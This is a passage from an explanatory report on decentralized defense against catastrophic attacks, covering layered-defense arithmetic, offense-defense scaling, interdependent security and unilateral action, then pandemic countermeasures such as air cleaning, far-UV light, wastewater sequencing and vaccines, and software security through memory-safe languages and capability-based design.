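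Defenders can hold risk steady as more people become capable of an attack if they keep adding independent layers of defense, each of which stops 90 percent of attempts. If the number of capable people grows 2 percent a year, it rises tenfold about every 115 years, so defenders need one new layer in that time. If the number doubled every year, as it might while a piece of software spreads, they would need a new layer every three years and four months. They probably could not find that many independent layers.

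Sotos also gives six reasons why inventing a defense may not end the danger:

- Several dangerous technologies may exist, each allowing many attacks that need different defenses.
- Exposure can last a very long time even if every attack eventually meets its match. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, people would be at risk for a million years.
- A defense has to be in use. Without a vaccine given in advance, people must detect the attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, make and distribute a remedy before the attack takes hold.
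- Some defenses may be impossible in principle, for instance if they required cells to stop responding to their surroundings.
- Someone must decide in time to activate the defense, and attackers can target the process of deciding.
- An attack that kills few people could still bring down a society by disrupting services it can't do without.

The objections about variety and endless exposure apply mainly to remedies for particular agents. They apply much less to a filter that removes nearly all airborne particles, because it doesn't need a new design for every germ. The filter also runs without anyone declaring an emergency. Sotos writes that letting individuals decide when to take a remedy would require more trust in the population than any government has yet developed. Defenses that always run avoid this problem, but only for the attacks they cover.

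He leaves open whether anything "short of pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero. Decentralized defense only has to make the product of E, P and the chance of getting through very small, which is easier. No arrangement of layers makes that product zero, so decentralized defense won't satisfy anyone who demands certainty.

### When both sides spend more

New technology usually strengthens attackers and defenders at once. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this balance can change simply because both sides invest more, although many writers treat it as a fixed property of a weapon or an era. The paper's simplest example is a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless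 because attackers can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value.

They apply this to "zero days," software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and both sides search at random. The attacker's stock of zero days is the number of flaws it finds times the share that the defender has missed.

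| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides increase their effort, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can mass its troops at a thinly held point until the defender has enough troops to hold every point.

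Four conditions together are sufficient for the pattern. A fully defended point must be safe. The defender must eventually be able to cover all the points. At lower levels of spending, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but at least partly succeed if it succeeds at any point.

A missile defense that can't cover everything can be overwhelmed by a larger attack, even if the defender has one interceptor for every missile. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, ten interceptors will on average let through five of ten missiles, and a hundred will let through fifty of a hundred. A ship that survives five hits may not survive fifty. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the air around the ship with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they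 think swarms of defensive drones might provide this coverage because drones can hover and coordinate.

They left attacks with pathogens to future work, and applying their conditions to those attacks gives a mixed result. Clean air and good masks could protect people against many airborne germs, and a society could in principle put them almost everywhere. Coverage wouldn't need to be complete, since an outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. With vaccines made for one germ at a time, defenders have more and more to cover, because an attacker can pick a germ that nobody has prepared for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

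The software model also assumes that programmers introduce no new flaws during the search. In practice, defenders must find flaws faster than programmers create them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favorable result also depends on companies investing in security, since an attacker who spends a little will beat a defender who spends nothing. In a separate paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favors, because the goal in either case is to push it further toward defense. That is sound advice for someone choosing what to build, but someone deciding whether defense can replace surveillance needs to know whether full coverage is achievable.

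### Whose effort counts

Defending every point is a different problem when each point has a different owner. In the 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that separate contributions can combine into a shared benefit. The economist Scott Barrett later used similar categories to explain why countries cooperate on some global problems and not others.

With a weakest-link good, the least careful participant sets the level of protection for everyone. Checking DNA orders is close to a weakest-link good. If nine suppliers refuse to sell a dangerous sequence and the tenth sells it to anybody, a determined buyer can get it from the tenth. In the layered model, the ten suppliers make up one layer, and adding an eleventh gives the attacker one more place to try.

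A best-shot good is one whose level is determined by the best single effort. Once one laboratory designs a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses, other laboratories' failed designs no longer matter. The rest of the world doesn't have to agree on anything, but somebody has to pay for the work, and everyone may prefer to wait for someone else to do it.

The total amount of a summation good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Each building with clean air lowers the spread of a disease a little, whether or not the building next door does the same. A few holdouts do limited harm, so a decentralized system can tolerate them more easily with summation goods than with any other kind.

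The case for a central authority is strongest for weakest-link goods. Bostrom describes such a good when he argues that a single country that refuses to monitor its people could endanger the whole world. When defenders can't make every supplier careful, they can sometimes put more money into other goods, such as vaccines and clean air, where one careless party can't undo everyone else's work.

### Careless neighbors

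A company may choose not to protect itself if its neighbors are careless, even when protection would otherwise benefit it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airlines that transfer bags to one another. In 1988, a bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline that screened only its own passengers' bags would still have been exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines.

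The model has two companies. An unprotected company has a probability p of causing itself a loss of size L, and a probability q of passing such a loss to the other. Protection costs c and removes the risks that originate in the company that buys it, but not the risk from the other company. A second loss adds no damage, since a plane, for example, can only be destroyed once.

If the neighbor is protected, a company without protection expects to lose pL, so protection pays when c is less than pL.

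If the neighbor is unprotected, a protected company has an expected cost of c + qL. An unprotected one expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL, where the factor 1 − p appears because the neighbor's bomb matters only if the company hasn't already suffered a loss of its own. Protection is therefore worthwhile when c is less than pL − pqL, or p(1 − q)L. This threshold is lower than when the neighbor is protected, because protection is worth less to a company that its neighbor may ruin anyway.

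For example, let p be 0.2, q be 0.1, L be 1,000 and c be 190. Each company's expected cost is then:

| | Neighbor protected | Neighbor unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Company protected | 190 | 290 |
| Company unprotected | 200 | 280 |

The cost of 190 falls between the thresholds of 180 and 200, so each company does best to copy the other. There are two stable outcomes, one in which both protect themselves and pay 190 each, and one in which neither does and each expects to lose 280. A subsidy of a little over 10 to one company would get it to protect itself whatever its neighbor did. The neighbor would then find protection worthwhile without a subsidy, and together they would be 180 better off.

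This result is hopeful for people who want safety without a central enforcer, but it holds only in a narrow range of costs. If protection cost 250, both companies would still be better off if both had it than if neither did, since 250 is less than 280. Yet each would drop it as soon as the other had it, because going unprotected would then cost only 200. A one-time push wouldn't be enough at that price, and the companies would need a lasting subsidy, a penalty or a binding agreement. In this example, a push is enough when protection costs between 180 and 200, but companies need continuing pressure when it costs between 200 and 280.

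Kunreuther and Heal note that on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others, the incentive to protect any one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Suppose a company has 20 unprotected neighbors, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing on a loss. Protection is then worth only 24 to the company, compared with 200 if all the neighbors were protected.

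A critical mass of protected companies can reverse this. If protection costs 100 and there are 21 such companies, it becomes worthwhile for the other seven once 14 have it. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) show in *Modeling interdependent risks* that, in their model, the smallest group that can lead everyone else to follow is also the cheapest to recruit. An industry association or a few large customers might therefore get all the companies to buy protection, which would otherwise take a regulator.

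The model assumes that companies bear their own losses in full. A small company can't lose more than it owns, so in a catastrophe its private L would be a tiny fraction of the harm, which would lower both thresholds. The model also treats p and q as fixed, whereas a terrorist might look for the company that has no protection. This would make it riskier to be the last company without protection and push the system back toward depending on its weakest link.

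### Twenty careful laboratories

Decentralization has another drawback, even if everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm and each member has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 20 laboratories that each have a 5 percent chance of error, the chance is 64 percent.

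When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia but had not done so when Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two shipped there in 1859, saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

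Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to end the curse without having one body make all the decisions. Members of a group can share their evidence before acting, though this fails if the evidence is itself dangerous. They can allow for the curse, as a sensible bidder does who knows that the winner of an auction has usually overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, four members who can't communicate should each act only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error in their estimates. Or they can keep their own opinions but defer to a vote, a law or a custom when they act. In 1974 American microbiologists voluntarily stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the next year agreed on guidelines.

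Modest rules would help. If a laboratory could go ahead only when at least two others independently agreed, the chance of a mistake in the example would fall from 64 percent to under 8 percent. This calculation again assumes that the laboratories' judgments are independent, but laboratories that read the same papers and compete for the same prizes may make the same mistakes.

Requiring everyone's agreement would create the opposite problem. If each of 20 laboratories had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful vaccine, the chance that at least one blocked it would be 64 percent. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse and cite vetoes at the United Nations Security Council as an example.

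They also admit that history may not support their advice. Many advances came from people who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among people with access to the papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession and argues that acting alone has done more good than harm. Even if that is true on average, it is weak support for letting one laboratory release something that nobody can recall, because a long run of benefits can't make up for one event that ends civilization. The historical record better supports protecting whistleblowers, whose warnings decentralized oversight depends on. Rules could make it hard for one person to release a dangerous organism while still making it easy for that person to report one.

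### Time to prepare

All these defenses take time to put in place. Defenders may get some warning with AI, because the most capable systems are expensive at first and cheap later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises what any given budget can achieve, so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

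The biggest developers should therefore usually encounter a dangerous capability first, and others will get it later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer," a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders can use this time to strengthen software, stockpile protective equipment or improve disease monitoring, and many of these measures don't involve AI.

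Toner offers the buffer as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and harmful to freedom. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments would start by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually be watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, but still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

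The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. The language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Pilz and colleagues report that one company claimed to match it two years later for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $100,000 after six years. If costs fell tenfold every year, the same drop would take three years. Toner thinks capabilities often move from a world-class computing center to a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years.

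The buffer can also vanish if a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, which gives everyone the capability at once and can't be undone. Theft of the parameters can have much the same effect. New techniques might also suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Biology may offer less warning than other fields, because some dangerous tools don't need a large budget. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. They add that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

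Toner would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and tests, so that defenders can start earlier, and with limited delays before developers release powerful models openly, so that defenders have longer to finish. Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" might demand a larger role for delay, since Toner's approach assumes that a defense exists and needs only time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do. Toner concedes that she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

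### Conditions that someone could test

Researchers could measure most of the quantities in these models by testing suppliers, software and laboratories, without watching private individuals. The main exception is the share of capable people who would attack. These people are too rare to count reliably, so a defense should still hold if there are ten times as many of them as expected. In the layered model, this means adding one independent layer that stops 90 percent of attempts.

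| What has to hold | What would show that it does not |
|---|---|
| Layers fail for different reasons | Test teams that attack all the layers together succeed far more often than the separate failure rates predict |
| New layers keep pace with the number of capable people | That number grows tenfold before defenders add another independent layer that stops 90 percent of attempts |
| Defenders can cover nearly every weak point | New weaknesses appear faster than defenders close old ones |
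| Every supplier of a critical item checks its customers | A test buyer whom one supplier refuses gets the item from another |
| Protection pays for each party once the others have it | Companies drop it when a temporary subsidy ends |
| No laboratory can take an irreversible step alone | One goes ahead after others have judged the same step too dangerous |
| Defenders finish before the capability spreads | Installing the defense takes longer than the capability takes to become cheap |

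## How far can protective measures stop an engineered pandemic?

Disease is the leading test case for decentralized defense because thousands of separate owners can add protection to buildings, homes and clinics, and that protection works no matter where the pathogen came from. Watching every small laboratory that could make a pathogen, by contrast, would require pervasive surveillance.

The MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt sets out the fullest plan in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people already had the skills to produce a pandemic virus if somebody credibly identified one, which nobody had yet done. He would delay that moment with a treaty against research that identifies such viruses, liability for catastrophes, and screening of DNA orders. Meanwhile, governments and companies would build systems to detect outbreaks early and prevent nearly all infections,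 so that food, water, power, policing and healthcare continue. Esvelt thinks this could make civilization "virtually immune" to the catastrophic misuse of biology. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others.

### Getting below one

To make an outbreak shrink, defenders have to get below a threshold of one new infection per case. Suppose each case of a new disease would infect 3 others. Masks block 80 percent of transmission to the people who wear them, and 60 percent of people do, so they prevent 48 percent of infections and lower the number to 1.56. Air cleaning that halves what remains brings it to 0.78:

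*3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.78*

Neither measure would be enough alone. Starting from 1,000 infections, the tenth round of transmission would produce about 85,000 new cases with masks only and about 80 with both measures. With both, each case would infect fewer than one other person on average, and the whole outbreak would total roughly 4.5 cases for every person infected at the start. An attacker who released the virus in several airports at once could cause a bigger outbreak, but new cases would still decline over time.

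This calculation assumes that nobody is immune, that people mix at random, that the two measures act independently, and that air is cleaned everywhere people infect one another. If a third of infections happen in homes without air cleaning, the average number of people each case infects rises to 1.04, and the outbreak slowly grows. If people who refuse masks mix only with one another, each case among them infects 1.5 others, however many other people wear them.

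The disease may also be worse than in the example. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) expect engineered viruses to be far more infectious than natural ones and to spread before symptoms appear. The last column of the table uses a reproduction number of 15, which is about that of measles.

| Measures | If each case would infect 3 | If each case would infect 15 |
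|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 |
| Masks | 1.56 | 7.8 |
| Masks, and air cleaning outside homes | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| Masks, and air cleaning everywhere | 0.78 | 3.9 |

Protective measures would together have to prevent two thirds of infections to stop the milder disease, and more than 93 percent to stop the measles-like one.

### Cleaner air

People spend about 90 percent of their time indoors, and the most contagious diseases tend to spread through fine airborne particles. Ventilation and filters work against all of these diseases, and Lerner and colleagues add that such general protection doesn't reveal to attackers which threats defenders worry about most.

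Engineers measure air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour. A device provides one if it lowers the amount of live virus as much as blowing in a roomful of clean air every hour would. In a well-mixed room where a sick person keeps exhaling, the virus level is roughly inversely proportional to this rate. Going from two air changes per hour to four halves the virus level, but halving it again takes another four, and the next halving takes another eight.

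Open windows can ventilate a room cheaply in a mild climate. Lerner and colleagues cite eight hospitals where open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, more than twice what mechanical ventilation usually provides in high-risk hospital rooms. Better filters in a central system do less. In one simulation of schools, good filters cut the risk of measles transmission by 28 percent, and the finest cut it by 33 percent. Air has to cross the room before it reaches such a filter, and most existing fans can't push enough air through it. A portable air cleaner can supply ten air changes an hour in a 15-by-15-foot room. People can also tape filters to a box fan for under $100 and run it for $80 to $90 a year.

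It is much less clear how many infections this prevents in practice. In the largest real-world trial in care homes, researchers randomly assigned 91 English homes, with 1,158 residents, to spend a winter with or without portable HEPA filters, which trap 99.97 percent of the hardest-to-catch particles. The filters made no difference to respiratory infections, according to the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* (July 2026).

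The university also reported high compliance, but the trial's paper acknowledged low adherence, according to *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center in Minnesota. A home counted as compliant if its filters ran at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly chose the lowest setting because it was quieter. One resident would switch off the nearest filter to save electricity. Two outside scientists independently calculated that the filters gave one or two air changes an hour, whereas the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. One of them, Joseph Allen of Harvard, said the data showed that "a small HEPA filter that's turned off doesn't work". Alastair Hay, who led the trial, considers its realism its main advantage because it estimates how filters perform given the usual difficulties of care homes.

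They could both be right, because the trial is fairly good evidence about how well noisy machines work when anyone can switch them off, but weak evidence about the effects of clean air.

Undersized filters can't explain every disappointing result. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (2024) describes an Australian trial whose purifiers delivered at least eight air changes an hour, or three in night mode. The control group had identical machines without the fine filter. Infections again showed no clear difference between the groups, according to Scimex's *HEPA-14 air filters may not slow the spread of infections*. The trial covered only three facilities, and the purifiers were in bedrooms, so residents still breathed unfiltered air in the shared rooms.

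Results from schools are more hopeful, though still far short of halving transmission. In 95 Italian classrooms, purifiers cut air pollution by 28 percent and absences by 11 percent, according to the review *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* (2026).

### Ultraviolet light

Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates microbes without forcing air through a filter, so it can be almost silent. The older kind shines across a room above people's heads, and air currents carry the virus up into the beam. In 1940 such lamps protected Philadelphia schoolchildren from a measles epidemic, as Zimmer and Gutman (2026) recount in the *New York Times*. Later attempts failed to repeat this success, and researchers have since blamed infections in places without lamps, such as school buses. The same gap in protection makes the outbreak grow again in the example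 above.

The older lamps are cheap for how well they work. A fixture costs $900 to $1,600, and Lerner and colleagues cite an estimate of about $300 a year for purchase and upkeep when fixtures are bought in bulk. In real hospital rooms, the lamps inactivated tuberculosis bacteria as fast as 24 air changes an hour would have removed them. However, they need high ceilings.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a 110-week trial of conventional ultraviolet appliances in four Australian care homes. Staff ran the appliances in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms for six weeks at a time, while matched areas went without. Residents had 227 respiratory infections in the treated periods and 248 in the others. The infection rate was 9 percent lower with the lamps, but the uncertainty ranged from 23 percent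 lower to 9 percent higher, so the difference could easily be chance. In an analysis added afterward, the researchers found 12.2 percent fewer infections a week. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and the result makes an effect that large unlikely, at least when bedrooms are left untreated.

Far-ultraviolet light (around 222 nanometers) could do more because lamps can shine it directly on people. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents over six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, and after adjustment for age it had 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections than the ten homes without lamps. Another had lamps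 in bedrooms as well, but its rate was only 31 percent lower, and the uncertainty range included a doubling of the rate.

More light should not have a smaller benefit. The study did not randomize the homes, and the more successful one had younger residents and daily cleaning of its common rooms. The count also included urinary infections, which often come from a person's own bacteria. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomized trial. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for one in Canadian long-term care.

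Exposure limits may matter as much as the trials. The Danish lamps kept to a limit of 23 millijoules per square centimeter a day, and Esvelt puts the dose that inactivates about 90 percent of exposed pathogens at 1 to 2 millijoules. A lamp that spreads the daily limit evenly over eight hours delivers that dose in roughly 20 to 40 minutes. This helps against virus that builds up in a room, but not against the breath that passes between two people talking. For that, Esvelt would like one millijoule every second, which over eight hours would add up to about 1,250 times the daily limit. He suggests lamps that brighten only when they detect speech or coughing, and hopes that new studies will justify higher limits. Researchers also need to check how much ozone the lamps produce in occupied rooms.

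### Respirators for essential workers

People can also protect themselves with respirators. A reusable respirator has a durable facepiece and replaceable filters, and the powered kind uses a battery-driven pump to supply filtered air. Esvelt uses measles as the hard case. Someone sharing a small room with a patient might face as many as 10,000 infectious units, of which a powered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six. No field trial has confirmed this calculation, and the wearer could still be infected by touching the outside of the mask while removing it. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet developed equipment that was both cost-effective and good enough for the worst pandemics.

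He would give such equipment first to the people who keep society running. In the United States, workers in food, water, energy and law enforcement make up 4.6 percent of the population, and adding those in healthcare and critical manufacturing brings the total to just over 10 percent. In 2022, he estimated that stockpiling and distributing enough for one person in seven would cost less than $300 per person.

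Giving respirators to 10 percent of people would not end an epidemic. Even if the respirators protected perfectly, they would lower the average number of people each case infects only from 3 to 2.7, assuming everyone mixed equally. But protected workers would keep the water running while other measures took effect, provided that the respirators were distributed in time.

### Finding an outbreak in the sewage

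Early warning is hardest when a disease causes symptoms late or not at all. HIV spread widely before doctors recognized it, and a similar new virus could infect much of the world before hospitals noticed anything unusual.

Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater, especially at airports. Software then looks for any sequence that grows exponentially at one site or starts appearing at several. This works even if the pathogen is unknown, so an attacker can't escape detection by choosing an unfamiliar one. Tests for particular germs are more sensitive, and laboratories can use them to map the spread once they know what to look for. If cases triple every five days, an outbreak detected 30 days sooner is about one seven-hundredth of the size.

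In 2022 Esvelt estimated that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network of the world's air hubs might cost tens of millions. The project behind the idea, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, is now called SecureBio Detection. Esvelt says the method can reliably detect every exponentially spreading threat, but he concedes that a single site can't detect one until its sequence has become noticeably more common. A virus that leaves little trace in sewage could therefore spread for a long time before detection.

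Unlike an exposure-notification app, wastewater monitoring doesn't rely on people's phones. A city treatment plant mixes the waste of so many people that a positive result doesn't identify anyone. This privacy protection weakens as the group gets smaller. Esvelt recommends sampling sewage from arriving flights, but airlines have a name for every seat on those flights. Indoor air sensors raise the same problem. *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, announces plans to test devices that identify microbes in the air of 60 schools. A positive reading in one classroom would narrow the search to a couple of dozen children.

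Monitoring becomes intrusive once officials can use it to identify someone, force tests on a small group, or search stored samples for human DNA. An operator could set a minimum number of people per sample, delete human sequences immediately, and release only results about disease. An independent auditor could check all three rules without seeing anyone's medical records.

### Vaccines and the hundred-day gap

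Clean air does nothing against a disease that spreads through sex, blood or mosquitoes. Lerner and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this limitation is partly offset because the most contagious diseases tend to be airborne, so an attacker who chose another route would usually have to accept slower spread. Far-ultraviolet light also disinfects surfaces, and health workers can wear gowns to protect against fluids. Vaccines can work whatever route the germ takes.

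Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus. Testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer, and the G7 countries, including the United States, have adopted a target of 100 days. The omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half in Europe within 100 days of being sequenced. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that a virus released at several airports would spread even faster.

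Buterin imagines open-source instructions that would let any modern medical facility make a new vaccine within weeks. Local production would shorten delivery to patients and make it harder for one country to hoard the supply. But safety testing would take just as long, and every additional site would have to show that it makes the vaccine correctly. Esvelt supports building rapid production plants worldwide, and he would save time by combining the first two phases of testing and vaccinating the people around each case. But he doesn't consider vaccines a reliable defense, because a capable attacker could make an agent that evades them.

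Slowing the spread makes a late vaccine far more useful. If each round of infection takes five days, there are 20 rounds in 100 days. Ignoring immunity, an outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases would reach about 7 million new cases in the last round if each case infected 1.56 others, but only about 38,000 if each infected 1.2. Even if masks and filters never bring the number of people each case infects below one, they may still keep the outbreak small enough for a vaccine to end it.

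### Who pays before the outbreak?

Most of these measures have to be in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, guesses that with years of warning some rich countries could protect themselves even from a pathogen that requires the strictest laboratory containment. Doing so would take mobilization on the scale of the Second World War, and he doesn't expect any nation to spend that much on a speculative threat.

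Esvelt hopes that savings from preventing ordinary illness will cover the cost of the cheaper measures. Common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or some $2,000 per worker, so employers would gain from anything that prevented enough of them. If the 9 percent reduction in the Australian ultraviolet trial was real and applied to every common infection in an office, it would be worth $180 per worker a year, or $1,800 for ten people sharing 100 square meters. At Esvelt's 2022 prices, far-ultraviolet lamps for that space would cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year. The older upper-room fixtures cost about $300 a year each, so the office would save money even if it needed several. Employers would still tend to buy too few, because they gain nothing from preventing their staff from infecting strangers.

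Governments and health services are funding some of the tests that could settle whether wider installation is worthwhile. ARPA-H has committed up to $156 million over five years to four teams, which will test sensors and automatic controls in hospitals, schools and daycare centers. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a planned randomized trial of ultraviolet devices in French nursing homes. In Canada, an infection-control coalition plans to install upper-room ultraviolet units throughout whole hospital facilities. The coalition had signed letters of intent with health authorities in Manitoba and British Columbia by late October, according to CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026).

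## Can software be secured faster than AI finds its flaws?

Programmers can repair a flaw in a program once and send the repair to every computer that runs it, whereas every building needs its own air filter. Defenders can also examine their code before they release it and sometimes prove mathematically that it lacks a certain kind of flaw. These advantages should make software unusually well suited to decentralized defense, but many computers never get the repairs, and AI now finds flaws faster than people fix them.

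### Old machines and one missed flaw

In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, a system from 2001, because nobody has updated the other software on it. He argues that failure does far more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails 997 times in 1,000 still gets into three systems, whereas a defender who installs one bad update can shut down a hospital or a payroll. Companies therefore test updates and wait for approvals before installing them. Ellis doesn't expect defense to catch up if it continues this way.

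Industrial equipment is even harder to protect. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worries about the control systems of power companies, pipelines and water utilities. Many of them use communication standards from 1979 or the early 1990s, designed for closed networks of trusted machines. In many installations, the devices don't properly check who is sending a command. A patch can't correct this design, so owners have to replace the equipment or keep it off networks that strangers can reach.

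Even owners who install every patch can be attacked through a single flaw that defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its defenders have a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one remains is 63 percent. To get it below 1 percent, they would need a 99.99 percent chance of finding each flaw. Searching harder helps, but it is often better to build software in which a whole class of flaws can't occur, or in which a flaw does little damage.

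### Languages that prevent a kind of mistake

In C and C++, the languages most operating systems are written in, a programming mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. Attackers can sometimes exploit such mistakes to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the faulty program before it runs or by stopping it when the error occurs.

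The best-known field evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google wrote much of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. It reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The yearly number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

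Google could leave the old code alone because people had already found and fixed many of its flaws, so most of the danger came from new code. AI may weaken that reasoning. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If old flaws become easy to find, defenders will have to rewrite or isolate more of the old code.

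Memory-safe languages also don't prevent logic bugs, which break unstated rules for how software should behave. A clinic's website might show one patient another patient's records without crashing or misusing memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

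### Fewer permissions

On many computers, a program runs with nearly all the permissions of the person who started it, so a calculator could read that person's tax returns. In capability-based security, which the computer scientists Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966, a program gets only the permissions it needs. It holds them as "capabilities", unforgeable tokens that each allow certain uses of one resource. When someone opens a letter in a word processor, the program receives a capability for that letter. An attacker who takes over the word processor can damage the letter but can't open the tax returns.

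Suppose a company runs 30 programs, and attackers have a 1 percent chance of taking over each one in a given year. If all 30 can read the customer records, the chance that the records are exposed that year is about 26 percent. If only three can, the chance is about 3 percent. These figures assume the takeovers are independent and that a program can't escape its limits after it is taken over, so the component that enforces the limits has to be very reliable. Some programs, such as backup software, need broad access to do their job.

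Peterson and colleagues considered capability-based upgrades to the software of the US electric grid by far the most urgent of their recommendations. They cited an estimate from the insurer Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the grid could cause up to $1 trillion in damage.

### Growing a secure system inside an insecure one

Nobody can switch off the world's computers and rebuild them on safer foundations, so Peterson and colleagues propose a "genetic takeover". The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things used a different genetic material, which DNA and its relatives gradually replaced. Engineers would gradually build a secure system inside the existing one. It would have to work alongside the old system and be useful from the start. Once enough people used it, they could move the remaining work over and let the old system become obsolete.

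Personal computers displaced much of the mainframe industry this way, after first doing jobs that mainframes didn't do. Building codes work similarly when they require owners to add earthquake reinforcement during other renovations, so a city becomes safer without demolishing everything at once.

In 2017 Peterson and colleagues listed several promising projects, including CHERI, which builds capabilities into computer hardware, and a way to run Linux on top of a secure core called seL4. None had been widely adopted. They also doubted that a disaster would help, because frightened organizations would spend more on familiar methods and avoid anything that seemed experimental. Android's gradual change of programming language is a more encouraging example, but Google controlled the code and could decide alone, while a power grid has many owners and suppliers and nobody can decide for all of them.

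### Proofs about programs

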